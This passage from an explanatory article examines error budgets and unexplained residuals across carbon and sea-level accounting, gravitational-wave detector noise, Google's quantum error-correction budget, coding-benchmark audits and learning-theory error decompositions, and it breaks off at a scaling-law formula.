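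The researchers then corrected several known biases. The vegetation models had used pre-industrial land cover, so they included carbon uptake by forests that people had since turned into farmland. Removing this uptake was the largest correction and reduced the land sink by 0.5 GtC a year. Other corrections raised the ocean sink by 0.2 GtC a year and land-use emissions by 0.1 GtC a year. The imbalance for 2014–2023 fell to about zero, and the trend was no longer significant.

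Each correction was smaller than the stated uncertainty of the term it changed, so the old budget had closed within its uncertainty despite all of these errors.

The new agreement may not show that the corrected budget is right, because researchers tend to look for mistakes while a budget has a gap and stop once the gap has gone. This can produce a mild form of closure by construction. In this case, there are good physical reasons for the corrections, and the researchers had high confidence in the direction of each one. The corrections also made the budget worse over a longer period, raising the cumulative imbalance since 1959 from 17 to 37 GtC, according to *Global Carbon Budget 2025*. This makes it less likely that the team chose corrections to close the gap, but it also means something in the earlier decades is still wrong.

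### Budgets that always balance

For 2025, the annual budget projects the land sink as whatever remains after the other four terms, so the imbalance is zero by construction, as the paper acknowledges. The same method would have put the 2024 land sink at 0.3 GtC instead of 1.9 GtC and removed the gap from the table. Readers would have seen the land sink collapse, with much of the apparent drop caused by carbon dioxide reaching the surface stations late. With the satellite growth rate, the remainder would have been about 1.4 GtC.

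A remainder can still be a useful clue, but it takes separate evidence to establish what it represents. Scientists noticed decades ago that the atmosphere was gaining less carbon than people emitted. Friedlingstein, Le Quéré and colleagues recount that until the late 1980s most of the difference was thought to go into the ocean, while the role of the land was so unclear that people spoke of a "missing sink". Field studies, forest inventories and vegetation models later confirmed that the land absorbs a large amount of carbon.

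*Atmospheric inversions* also close by construction. They use carbon dioxide measurements from many places and models of the winds to infer where the gas came from. An inversion takes fossil emissions as known and adjusts the land and ocean flows until they match the atmospheric measurements, so its zero imbalance is not evidence that the flows are right. However, researchers can compare its individual entries with those of the vegetation models. The table gives the net carbon that the land absorbed in 2015–2024, after subtracting land-use emissions, in GtC a year.

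| Region | Vegetation models | Inversions |
|---|---|---|
| North of 30° N | 0.9 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.4 |
| Tropics | 0.4 ± 0.5 | −0.2 ± 0.6 |
| South of 30° S | about 0 | about 0 |
| World | 1.4 ± 0.7 | 1.3 ± 0.3 |

The two methods agree closely at the global level, but only because their disagreements in the north and the tropics cancel. Although neither disagreement is significant on its own, the methods give different answers about whether tropical forests absorb or release carbon, and the global figures don't show this. Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues likewise caution that the near-zero imbalance of the latest decade could result from errors that offset each other.

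### The sea-level budget

The sea-level budget has a measured total and two main contributions. Satellite radar altimeters measure the height of the sea surface, which gives the total. The sea rises partly because melting ice and other water from land add mass to the ocean. Researchers calculate this mass from changes in the Earth's gravity, which the GRACE satellite pair and later its successor, GRACE Follow-On, have measured. The sea also rises because water expands as it warms. Researchers calculate this expansion from the temperature and salinity of the upper 2,000 m of the ocean, which thousands of drifting instruments called Argo floats measure.

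Early versions of the sea-level budget did not close, because in the 1990s the known contributions added up to less than the observed rise. This shortfall prompted much of the later research. The sum agreed well with the measured total once the gravity satellites and the floats were both working. *Revisiting Sea-level and global water budgets for the period 1993-2022* (Blazquez, Meyssignac and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) finds that the budget closes until 2015, with residuals below 0.3 mm a year. For comparison, the sea rose by about 3.4 mm a year between 1993 and 2022. Earlier studies had also found that the budget closed up to 2016.

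After that, the measured rise in sea level began to exceed the sum of its causes by more than twice the uncertainty. Barnoud and colleagues (2021) looked for faults in both the instruments that measured the total and those that measured the causes, in *Contributions of Altimetry and Argo to Non-Closure of the Global Mean Sea Level Budget*.

The researchers found an error in the contributions. Salinity data from the floats became unreliable after about 2015 because of faulty sensors and problems in how analysts edited the data. Salty water is denser than fresh water, so a sensor that drifts towards higher salinity makes the water column appear to shrink. Averaged over the whole ocean, real changes in salinity have a negligible effect on sea level. The researchers could therefore calculate the expansion from temperature alone, which improved the closure by about 40%.

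Barnoud and colleagues also examined the measured total. An altimeter times a radar pulse to the sea and back, but water vapour slows the pulse. The Jason-3 satellite carried a radiometer to measure the vapour so that analysts could correct for the delay. If the radiometer drifts, the data show a false rise or fall in sea level. Barnoud and colleagues estimated that this correction could contribute an uncertainty of up to 0.2 mm a year, and they concluded that errors in altimetry alone could not explain the gap. Later work confirmed that the radiometer had drifted.

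This diagnosis partly succeeded. Three independent measuring systems had agreed for a decade, so a new disagreement was informative, and researchers could trace part of it to one kind of sensor. But Blazquez and colleagues report that the known problems with the floats, the radiometer and the gravity satellites are together too small to explain the whole gap.

### What remains of the sea-level gap

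One candidate is warming below 2,000 m, where most Argo floats do not reach. Blazquez and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Cazenave and colleagues that the deep ocean contributed 0.4 ± 0.15 mm a year between 2005 and 2022, up to four times as much as earlier work suggested. The Debrief, a news site, reports that the researchers believe this could explain most of the discrepancy since 2016.

If the deep ocean had contributed a steady 0.4 mm a year since 2005, it should have opened a gap before 2016 as well, but the budget closed to within 0.3 mm a year in that period. Deep warming would explain the gap better if it had accelerated, or if some other error had hidden it in the earlier years. Other researchers have suggested that the correction for slow movements of the Earth's crust is wrong, or that the budget neglects how the sea floor deforms as water and ice shift.

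Blazquez and colleagues tried to identify the faulty term with an *inverse method*. They adjusted all the terms at once to bring the budget close to balance, allowing larger changes to the more uncertain terms, and then checked whether any change exceeded that term's uncertainty. They could close the budget within the combined uncertainties from 2004 to 2016, but not from 2017 onward at the one-sigma level. The adjustments were modest for altimetry and large for the ocean mass from gravity data, so the researchers suspect the transition from GRACE to GRACE Follow-On.

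The size of an adjustment is not enough to identify the faulty term. In the simplest version of the method, with independent errors and exact closure, the gap is divided among the terms in proportion to their squared uncertainties. If two terms have uncertainties of 1 and 2, a gap of 5 moves the first by 1 and the second by 4, whichever is wrong. The method is therefore likely to attribute most of the gap to the term that people already trusted least, and it will miss a fault in an instrument whose stated uncertainty is too small.

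Another result in the same preprint complicates the case against the gravity data. The researchers also estimate the ocean's added mass by adding up the water lost from ice sheets, glaciers and the land. With this estimate in place of the gravity data for the ocean, the gap after 2015 remains. That is hard to explain if the ocean gravity data are the main problem, unless the second estimate has a similar error.

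By contrast, *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances since 1960* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports closure within 0.18 mm a year for every period analysed. According to ScienceAlert, the periods were 1960–2023, 1993–2023 and 2005–2023. All three include many years before the problem began. Suppose an error of 0.5 mm a year began in 2017. A straight line fitted to 2005–2023 would be off by only about 0.15 mm a year, because the first 12 years would not contain the error. Both papers may therefore be right about the periods they tested. They also use different data, so some of the disagreement may have other causes.

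The residuals also differ by region. Bouih, Barnoud and colleagues (2025), in *Regional sea level trend budget over 2004–2022*, find large residuals in the North Atlantic and suspect the salinity data there, though they do not exclude other causes. Blazquez and colleagues find gaps there too, and also around Australia and, to a lesser extent, in the North Pacific. They suggest that the budget underestimates expansion in the deep ocean or that altimetry overestimates the rise. Setting salinity aside repaired part of the global budget, but it is not an option in a regional budget, because fresh and salty water can move between regions and change the local sea level.

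### Where to split the comparison

Suppose the error budget for a question-answering system predicts 300 failures in 1,000 questions, and its builders measure exactly 300. They then split the questions into two groups and find 150 failures among questions with a one-word answer, where the budget predicted 100, and 150 among questions that require several documents, where it predicted 200. The totals matched only because these two errors cancelled out, so the budget is a poor guide to what the system needs.

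The most useful split is one where the suspected causes would behave differently. Carbon researchers learn a lot from El Niño years because drought affects the land much more than it affects fossil fuel use. Splitting by date helps when someone has replaced an instrument or a model. Physicists compare a detector's predicted and measured noise at each frequency because different sources dominate at different frequencies.

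Splitting leaves less data in each group and creates more chances of a false alarm. If the builders compare 20 independent groups and nothing is wrong, there is still about a 64% chance that at least one ratio will fall outside ±2. They should treat an isolated gap as tentative and test it on new questions.

The builders should also split the unexplained failures in ways that could reveal an error in the measured total. For example, if two people wrote the answer key and most of the unexplained failures are on questions that one of them handled, the builders should check that person's answers before changing the system's retriever or writer.

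## Measuring a contribution by changing its source

When an error budget does not close, its builders need better evidence about the individual entries. The best evidence usually comes from deliberately changing one source and measuring how the total error changes.

Observing the system in normal operation is easier, but it can mislead in two ways. Suppose the question-answering system's retriever misses documents mostly on obscure questions, and the writer also does badly on obscure questions. Retriever misses will then tend to correlate with wrong answers, even on questions where a perfect document would not have helped. Observation can also fail to reveal a real cause. If every document in the collection is equally out of date, staleness cannot correlate with wrong answers, however many it causes, because it never varies.

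An experimenter who decides when a source changes avoids both problems. The physicists who run gravitational-wave detectors and the engineers who build Google's quantum processors have made detailed budgets this way, and both groups can check them against measured totals.

### Noise injection

A gravitational-wave detector splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down perpendicular arms several kilometres long, and recombines them. A passing gravitational wave stretches one arm and shrinks the other. The change in length divided by the length is called the *strain*. *LIGO* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2007) describes American detectors that can sense strains smaller than one part in 10²¹. At that sensitivity, sound, magnetic fields, stray light and the detector's own electronics can produce noise that hides a wave.

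The engineers measure how much noise a source contributes by *noise injection*. They disturb the source by a known amount, measure how much the output changes, and divide that change by the size of the disturbance to get the *coupling*, or sensitivity coefficient. Then they stop the disturbance, measure the source's normal level, and multiply it by the coupling to get the source's contribution.

For example, the laser at Virgo, a detector in Cascina, Italy, flickers slightly in brightness. *Advanced Virgo during the LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA fourth observing run* (Acernese, Agapito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coupling, the apparent strain per unit of relative change in brightness, is 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ between 50 and 400 Hz. The normal flicker is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per √Hz, the usual unit for the strength of random noise at a given frequency. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵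 per √Hz, less than a tenth of the detector's total noise.

This contribution was too small to see in the output. When noise adds in quadrature, a source one tenth as large as everything else combined raises the total by only 0.5%. If the engineers make the source a hundred times stronger, it becomes ten times as large as everything else combined and dominates the output.

The engineers repeat the calculation for each source and add the contributions in quadrature at each frequency, because the sources are mostly unrelated. They can then compare this predicted total with the measured noise across the whole spectrum.

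Noise injection also has weaknesses. A loudspeaker may shake the floor as well as the air, so the coupling attributed to sound would include some vibration. The multiplication also assumes that the output responds in proportion to the disturbance, which is not true of scattered light at Virgo. Some laser light bounces off the benches that hold the optics and re-enters the main beam. When a bench sways less than once a second, this light can create noise at frequencies up to 30 Hz. A simple coupling at each frequency cannot describe this, so Virgo's engineers use a nonlinear model and measure its scaling factor.

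### More than a hundred sources

*Virgo Detector Characterization and Data Quality* (Acernese, Agathos and colleagues, 2022) describes the noise budget for Virgo's third observing run, from April 2019 to March 2020. The budget includes more than 100 sources, and only some of its numbers come from injections.

| Source | How engineers found its level | How they found its coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and magnetic fields | Microphones and magnetometers near the detector | Injection |
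| Systems that control the distances between mirrors | Measurement | Mostly measurement |
| Electronics of the light sensors | Measurement with a shutter closed over each sensor | Model of the detector |
| Electronics that drive the mirrors | Laboratory measurement before installation | Model of the detector |
| Quantum noise of the light | Model | Model of the detector |

The entries at the bottom of the table depend on the engineers' model of the detector. They checked the model against the detector's measured calibration, and it agreed to within 10%. This agreement supports the couplings the model predicts, but it is weaker evidence than disturbing each source separately.

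The budget also counts a little noise twice. The measured noise of two of the control systems already includes electronic and quantum noise from their sensors, which the budget also lists separately. Acernese and colleagues judged the overlap negligible and left it in.

### The part that nobody could explain

For the original LIGO detectors, Abbott and colleagues report that known sources explained the noise very well above 150 Hz, and to within a factor of 2 between 40 and 100 Hz. Because independent noise sources add in quadrature, a missing source that doubled the total noise would have to be about 1.7 times as large as all the known sources combined. Advanced LIGO, the upgraded version, also started out with unexplained noise at low frequencies, but it still made the first detection of a gravitational wave in 2015, so a detector can work before its error budget accounts for all of its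 noise.

Virgo's engineers summarise a noise spectrum by the detector's *range*, the average distance at which it could detect the merger of two neutron stars. They measure range in megaparsecs (Mpc), each about 3.3 million light years. On 8 February 2020, when the detector was close to its best sensitivity, the noise budget implied a range of 66 Mpc, but the measured noise gave 59 Mpc. Acernese and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the noise limiting such detections was unaccounted for.

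The 7 Mpc gap between the budget and the measurement understates how much the engineers did not know. One of the entries behind the budget's 66 Mpc is "flat noise", whose physical origin nobody had identified. The engineers could still estimate its size because they had measured how its level changed with one of the detector's settings. They calculated that removing it would have extended the range by 10 Mpc, more than the gap itself.

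Separating the frequencies also shows that the gap had more than one cause. Above 1 kHz, the noise was about 5% higher than expected because a device for reducing quantum noise had slowly degraded during the run. Between 20 and 50 Hz, 30% of the noise remained unexplained. If that percentage refers to amplitude, an independent missing source would have to be about 70% as large as the total noise in that band.

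### A curve in place of a cause

Before Virgo's fourth observing run (April 2024 to November 2025), engineers installed a *signal recycling mirror* at the detector's output. It sends some of the light back into the detector to widen the band of frequencies it can sense. The new arrangement was hard to control, and the median range during the run was only 53 Mpc.

Between 50 and 200 Hz, the measured noise was well above the sum of the modelled sources. Acernese and colleagues added a term for the excess. The term is roughly proportional to 1/f^0.6, where f is frequency, multiplied by the detector's optical response, which is how strongly the detector reacts at each frequency. Near 100 Hz, it is about as large as the quantum noise or the thermal noise of the mirror coatings. Because the researchers fitted the term to the gap, the new total matches the measured noise in this band by construction.

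The fitted term describes how large the excess noise is and how it varies with frequency. It does not identify what produces the noise. A good fit is also no evidence of a single source, because the term would fit just as well if two unrelated sources added up to a similar curve.

The researchers varied a small difference between the arm lengths that lets some light reach the output, and the excess noise changed in proportion. This ruled out noise from the extra light frequencies that the detector uses for control, because that noise would not depend on the difference. They also tilted the signal recycling mirror slightly out of alignment, which reduced the detector's bandwidth from about 430 Hz to 190 Hz. The excess noise, expressed as strain, changed, which ruled out shaking of the mirrors at the ends of the arms. Noise from shaking mirrors would have stayed the same because the calibration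 corrects for the detector's response.

That left light in distorted beam shapes, known as *higher-order modes*, which builds up between the signal recycling mirror and the rest of the detector. The researchers took the curve they had fitted with the mirror aligned and calculated what it should become with the mirror tilted. They could explain the change only by including both the new optical response and the weaker build-up of distorted light. This gives the fitted term some support, because the calculation could have failed. But the researchers still do not know what makes the distorted light noisy.

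They improved the detector without knowing that. Tilting the mirror by about two millionths of a radian raised the range from about 40 to 55 Mpc, although it also narrowed the bandwidth and made the device for reducing quantum noise ineffective. Another noise of unknown origin, which fell as 1/f⁴, limited the detector at lower frequencies.

### Google's quantum processors

A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which are far more prone to error than the bits in an ordinary computer. To protect the information, engineers spread one *logical qubit* over many physical qubits and check them repeatedly for signs of error. A program called a *decoder* uses these checks to infer which errors probably occurred. The logical qubit fails when a wrong inference changes the stored information.

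Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, tested a design called the *surface code*. Its size is given by its *distance* d, usually an odd number, and it uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits, so distance 3 takes 17 and distance 5 takes 49. The researchers measured how much the larger code helps by

Λ = ε_d / ε_(d+2)

where ε_d is the logical error rate per cycle of checks at distance d. If Λ is 2, increasing the distance by two halves the logical error rate. If Λ is below 1, the larger code makes things worse.

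The logical error rate is a poor total for an error budget, because contributions to it do not add. In theory, it is proportional to p^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, so at distance 5 doubling every physical error rate makes the logical error rate eight times higher. But the theory also implies that 1/Λ is proportional to p. The researchers therefore made a budget for 1/Λ:

1/Λ = Σ wᵢpᵢ

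Here pᵢ is the measured error rate of component i, and wᵢ is its weight, or sensitivity coefficient. The contributions add directly because they come from small probabilities of separate faults.

The researchers got the weights from a simulation of a 72-qubit chip. They started from the measured error rates, increased one type of error, and calculated how much 1/Λ changed. This is also an intervention, but on a model of the chip, so the accuracy of the weights depends on the accuracy of the model. The table gives the results. A CZ gate is an operation on two qubits, crosstalk is unwanted interaction between nearby qubits, and leakage is when a qubit leaves the two states it is supposed to use.

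| Source | Error rate | Weight | Contribution to 1/Λ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CZ gates, without crosstalk or leakage | 0.28% | 65 | 0.182 | 41% |
| Crosstalk during CZ gates | 0.055% | 91 | 0.050 | 11% |
| Leakage during CZ gates | 0.020% | 108 | 0.022 | 5% |
| Idling while other qubits are measured | 0.9% | 10 | 0.090 | 20% |
| Readout | 0.8% | 6 | 0.048 | 11% |
| Reset | 0.15% | 6 | 0.009 | 2% |
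| Single-qubit gates | 0.062% | 63 | 0.039 | 9% |
| Leakage from heating | 0.025% | 18 | 0.005 | 1% |

Errors related to CZ gates make up nearly 60% of the budget, idling 20%, readout and reset about 12%, and single-qubit gates 9%. CZ gates contribute the most because their errors have a larger weight, partly because a qubit in the middle of the code takes part in four CZ gates in every cycle. Idling and readout go wrong about three times as often as a CZ gate, so someone who looked only at the error rates would probably start by fixing one of those.

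### Comparing the budget with the chip

The contributions add up to 0.445, which gives a Λ of 2.25. Simulating distance-3 and distance-5 codes with all the errors present at once gives 2.17. The difference is about 4%, so the weighted sum is a good approximation. Another simulation tested a much larger change by halving all the component error rates. This should double Λ if the response is proportional, and Λ rose from about 2.14 to 4.5.

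A sum and a simulation can agree with each other without matching the chip. When the researchers applied the same decoder to data from the chip, the budget turned out to have overpredicted Λ by 20%. That puts the measured value at about 1.8 or 1.9, depending on which of the two predictions the percentage refers to. The unexplained part of 1/Λ is about 0.09, as large as the entry for idling, the second-largest in the budget. The researchers conclude that they had captured most, but not all, of the sources of error.

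Comparing the predicted Λ of 2.25 with the average of 2.18 that the same chip achieved in repeated tests would make this gap look smaller than it is, because the two numbers describe systems with different decoders. The repeated tests used a neural-network decoder, which corrects errors more accurately than the decoder in the budget and therefore changes the total error.

For a second chip, with 105 qubits, both the simulated and experimental values of Λ are published. The simulation gave 2.25 ± 0.02, coincidentally the same figure as the budget for the smaller chip, and the experiment gave 2.04 ± 0.02 with the same decoder. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* calls this reasonable agreement, and it is reasonable for forecasting the performance of larger codes. But the difference is more than seven times the combined uncertainty of the two fits. Those uncertainties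 exclude errors in the measured component rates, so the true significance is lower, though the difference is in the same direction as on the smaller chip.

The residual affects how much improvement to expect from a repair. According to the budget, halving the ordinary error of the CZ gates would raise Λ from 2.25 to about 2.8. If the real chip starts at 1.9 and the unexplained errors stay as they are, the same repair would raise Λ only to about 2.3.

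The researchers also injected errors on the 105-qubit chip itself by rotating all the qubits through small angles, and measured how quickly the logical error rate rose. It rose as a power of the physical error rate, as theory predicts, but the exponents were only about 80% as large as expected. They suspect that errors on the chip are more correlated than the theory assumes. Because the experiment disturbed every qubit at once, it tested the overall response but could not check the weight of any particular component.

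A more specific test measured the effect of leakage. In every cycle, the chips perform an operation that returns leaked qubits to their normal states. Switching this operation on increased Λ by 35% on the 72-qubit chip, but reduced the rate at which the checks detected errors by only 12%. Judging the importance of leakage by the detection rate would therefore have badly underestimated it. Leaked qubits can stay leaked for several cycles, and the resulting string of related errors is harder to decode correctly.

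Leakage accounts for only 6% of the budget, but the budget assumes that the removal operation is working. An engineer who dropped the operation because leakage's share is small would lose about a quarter of Λ.

### Stray error and double counting

Google's researchers had published a similar budget in 2021 for *repetition codes*, which are simpler than surface codes and protect against only one of the two basic types of qubit error. The component errors added up to slightly less than the measured 1/Λ, and the researchers labelled the difference "stray error". They explained how they had calculated it, but in a chart that label makes the remainder look like another measured source of error, alongside gates and readout.

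Google's later budgets model crosstalk and leakage explicitly, as separate entries. This is more informative, but it can lead to *double counting*, or including the same error under two headings. A test of a CZ gate measures the gate's error rate from all causes. If some of those errors come from leakage, and the budget lists both the full gate error and the leakage, it counts the leakage twice.

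In their 2022 surface-code paper, and again in 2024, the researchers avoided this by estimating the errors from causes they could model separately and subtracting them from the gate's measured error. They entered only the remainder as ordinary gate error. For example, if a gate goes wrong 0.36% of the time, and separate measurements attribute 0.06 percentage points to crosstalk and 0.02 to leakage, the entry for ordinary gate error should be 0.28%.

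The subtraction removes the double counting but makes the gate entry a remainder as well. If the researchers underestimated crosstalk by 0.02 percentage points, they would overestimate ordinary gate error by the same amount. With the 2024 weights, 1/Λ would change by only about 0.005, far too little for a closure check to reveal the mistake. An engineer might then spend months improving gates when the problem was crosstalk.

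Even so, subtracting at the level of a single gate does not guarantee that the whole budget will add up. The researchers measured the gates and Λ in separate experiments, so the budget could still fail to account for Λ, as it partly did in 2024.

Component tests also provide little information about very rare events. The researchers ran a repetition code of distance 29 on the 72-qubit chip for 2 × 10¹⁰ cycles. The logical error rate fell as expected up to a distance of about 15, then began to level off, reaching a floor of about 10⁻¹⁰ per cycle. They traced the failures at the largest distances to bursts that hit around 30 neighbouring qubits simultaneously, about once an hour. The cause of the bursts is unknown. Such rare events have almost no effect on an average error rate, so they became visible only after the code had suppressed nearly all other errors.

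### What a linear budget needs

The detector and quantum budgets are useful despite their gaps, partly because engineers can change many of the sources separately. They can close a shutter over one light sensor or switch off one operation while the rest of the machine keeps running. When they cannot change a source, as with the quantum noise of light, they can calculate its contribution from well-tested physics.

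The disturbances can also be small enough that the system works much as it did before. A faint variation in laser brightness does not change how Virgo responds to sound. But tilting the signal recycling mirror changed the detector's response to many things at once, so the researchers had to work out how the tilt had affected the whole detector before they could interpret the result.

Within that range, the response is close to linear, partly because the engineers chose a total with that property. Google's budget works for 1/Λ but would fail for the logical error rate, and it would be unreliable for a much worse chip. In simulations where going from distance 3 to distance 5 gives a Λ of 1.3 or less, making the code larger eventually stops helping, so 1/Λ at one size no longer predicts 1/Λ at another. Some quantum error budgets add interaction terms for sources whose combined effect differs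 from the sum of their separate effects.

Finally, engineers can repeat their experiments under nearly the same conditions. Google's researchers ran the 72-qubit chip 16 times over 15 hours, and Λ had a standard deviation of 0.07, about 3%. If they changed a component and Λ rose by 1%, a single comparison would not show that the change had helped. They would need many runs, preferably alternating the old and new versions so that slow drift affected both equally.

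The builders of the question-answering system could try an experiment like noise injection. Suppose the retriever misses the right document on 200 of the 1,000 questions. The builders pick 100 of the other 800 questions at random, replace the correct document with an irrelevant one, and find that 60 more answers are wrong. The coupling is 0.6 failures per missing document, so they estimate that the 200 natural misses cause about 120 failures.

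The experiment shows that missing documents cause wrong answers on the 100 questions the builders changed. Applying the 0.6 to the retriever's natural misses assumes that those misses affect the writer's answers in the same way, which could easily be false. The natural misses may fall on obscure questions that the writer has little chance of answering from its training, or on questions so confusing that the right document would not have helped. A wrongly retrieved document is also likely to look more relevant than one chosen at random, and may lead to wrong answers more often. The builders could estimate the real effect more closely by injecting documents that resemble the retriever's actual mistakes, and by measuring the coupling separately for easy and obscure questions.

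## Dividing the error of a single model

Engineers can rarely change one part of a trained model separately, as they can with a gravitational-wave detector, because training adjusts all of the model's parameters together. Researchers therefore tend to divide a model's error by cause instead of by component. Some of the error arises because the inputs do not contain enough information to determine the answer, some because the model is too simple, some because it had too little training data, and some because training stopped too early. The total error being divided is itself a measurement, and it is often less certain than it looks.

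### How many failures there really were

Suppose a model fails 30% of a test with 500 tasks. For a random sample of tasks, the standard uncertainty of that figure is about 2 percentage points. An error budget whose entries combine to 27% leaves a residual of 3 points, which is only 1.5 times the uncertainty even if the entries are exact. If the entries also have an uncertainty of 2 points, the ratio falls to about 1. A missing source that causes a tenth of the failures could therefore easily go unnoticed. With exact entries, a 3-point residual would reach twice its uncertainty with about 930 tasks, and a 1-point residual would need 8,400.

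Running the model several times on each task averages out the randomness in its answers, but not the error from which tasks happened to be included in the test. Tasks from the same source also tend to be easy or hard together, so 500 of them may give a less precise estimate than 500 independent tasks.

A larger test does nothing to reduce marking errors. Let t be the true failure rate, a the share of wrong answers that get a pass, and b the share of right answers that get a fail. The measured failure rate is

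m = t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b

If t is 25%, a is 4% and b is 8%, the measured failure rate is 24% + 6% = 30%. A fifth of the measured failures are false, so dividing the whole 30% between faults in the model wrongly attributes these failures to the model. If the marking errors stay the same, the false share grows as the model improves. At a true failure rate of 5%, the measured rate is 12.4%, and more than 60% of those failures are false.

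### Two audits of coding tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from 12 open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests it cannot see. AI companies used the set as a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score had reached 80.9% by early 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set. In 49 cases, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that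 gives the function another name fails. In another 26 cases, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

A model can fail a flawed problem with code that really is wrong, and it can also pass one. The audit therefore does not show that the 82 flawed problems explain nearly all of the roughly 95 failures of a model that scores 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, apparently with some help from memory. On one of them, its reasoning referred to release notes that describe a parameter the tests required but the problem description left out. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Passes that rely on memory are false if the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model handles new problems.

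The audit was also much better placed to find false failures than false passes, because it covered only problems that o3 often failed.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed 200 (27.4% of the public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

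Some of this benchmark's tests check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem with 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed only 144, so it passed at least 56 broken tasks even by the lower count of broken tasks. An error budget therefore cannot treat the share of broken tasks as the share of false failures. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

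*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes one person's audit of the whole set, which puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's figure is higher partly because it also counts tasks that are too easy to pass. Without those, the engineers' 34.1% falls to about 25%.

Experts can estimate the marking errors by rechecking a random sample of the failures and another of the passes. Suppose they recheck 100 of the failures in the 500-task test and find that 20 are false. False failures then account for about 6 of the 30 points, give or take 1.2. If they also recheck 100 passes and find that one is false, the original failure rate leaves out about 0.7 points, give or take 0.7. The corrected failure rate is 30 − 6 + 0.7 = 24.7%. Rechecking only the failures takes less work, but it can only lower the estimated failure rate, because it cannot find false passes.

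### Splitting error by origin

Learning theorists divide a model's error by comparing the model with three others that exist mostly on paper. Let R(f) be the expected error of a predictor f on new cases, and consider four predictors:

- f\* is the best possible predictor that uses the available inputs.
- f₁ is the best predictor that this kind of model could represent.
- f₂ is the predictor of this kind that best fits the training data.
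- f₃ is the model that training actually produced.

Then

R(f₃) = R(f\*) + [R(f₁) − R(f\*)] + [R(f₂) − R(f₁)] + [R(f₃) − R(f₂)]

The terms on the right are, in order, the *irreducible error*, the *approximation error* (this kind of model is too simple), the *estimation error* (the wrong predictor fit the limited data best) and the *optimisation error* (training did not find the best fit). If the four predictors have errors of 10%, 15%, 23% and 25%, the contributions are 10, 5, 8 and 2 percentage points, which add up to the model's 25% error.

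The terms add up to 25% by construction, whatever the intermediate numbers are, because each of those numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If someone mistakenly puts the error of f₁ at 40% instead of 15%, the approximation error becomes 30 points and the estimation error becomes −17 points, but the sum is still 25%.

Researchers can measure R(f₃) by testing the model on new cases, but they usually cannot measure the other three. They do not have the best possible predictor, and they would need unlimited data to find f₁. With a large neural network, they generally cannot tell whether training found the best fit. A model that fits its training data less closely than the best fit does sometimes performs better on new cases, which makes the optimisation error negative.

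Researchers can double the training data, train for longer or use a larger model, and see how much the error falls. This measures what each repair achieves, which is often what they want to know, but it does not isolate one term of the error. A larger model, for example, can represent more functions but may also need more data to choose between them.

### Bias, variance and noise

Another identity applies to squared errors. Suppose a courier firm uses a model to predict how long each delivery will take. The actual time is y = g(x) + ε, where x is the information the model receives about the delivery, g(x) is the average time for deliveries with those details, and ε is random variation with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². A model trained on one batch of past deliveries predicts f(x). Models trained on other batches would give slightly different predictions, and f̄(x) is the average of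 them all. The error of one prediction is

y − f = ε + (g − f̄) + (f̄ − f)

Now square both sides and average over many new deliveries with the same details and many training batches. The products of different terms average to zero, because ε has nothing to do with the training batch and f̄ − f is zero on average by definition. That leaves

average of (y − f)² = σ² + (g − f̄)² + average of (f − f̄)²

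The terms on the right are the noise, the squared *bias* and the *variance*. If the noise is 3 minutes, the bias is 2 minutes and the predictions vary by 1 minute between training batches, the mean squared error is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the rms error is 3.7 minutes.

This is addition in quadrature. As with the machine that has fixed offsets, the result therefore describes an average over many models and may be far off for the one the firm uses.

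The identity also does not hold when answers are scored as right or wrong. If most training batches produce a model that gets a case wrong, variation between the models improves the average score on that case, because a few of them get it right.

The firm can estimate the variance by retraining its model on different batches. To separate bias from noise, it needs several deliveries with identical details, because otherwise it can measure only the two combined. The scatter of those deliveries' actual times is the noise, and the difference between their average time and f̄ is the bias.

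Noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If the model receives only the distance, a traffic jam is noise, but live traffic data would make some of that noise predictable. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2025) builds this point into a longer identity, with terms for errors in the inputs, errors in the recorded outcomes that the model learned from, the model's failure to capture the true relationship, and the remaining randomness. The paper defines these terms by comparison with a perfectly chosen and perfectly measured set of inputs, which nobody has, so most of the terms cannot be calculated, and they again add up to the total error by definition.

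Yan and Rahal conclude that nobody can know whether all the reducible error has been removed, and that people should be tentative about calling an outcome unpredictable. This warning is fair for predictability in general, but it matters less to an engineer whose inputs are fixed, because repeated cases with identical inputs still show how much error is unavoidable with those inputs.

### One total, two sets of shares

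Developers of language models have a fitted formula that resembles the learning theorists' decomposition. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a *scaling law* to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

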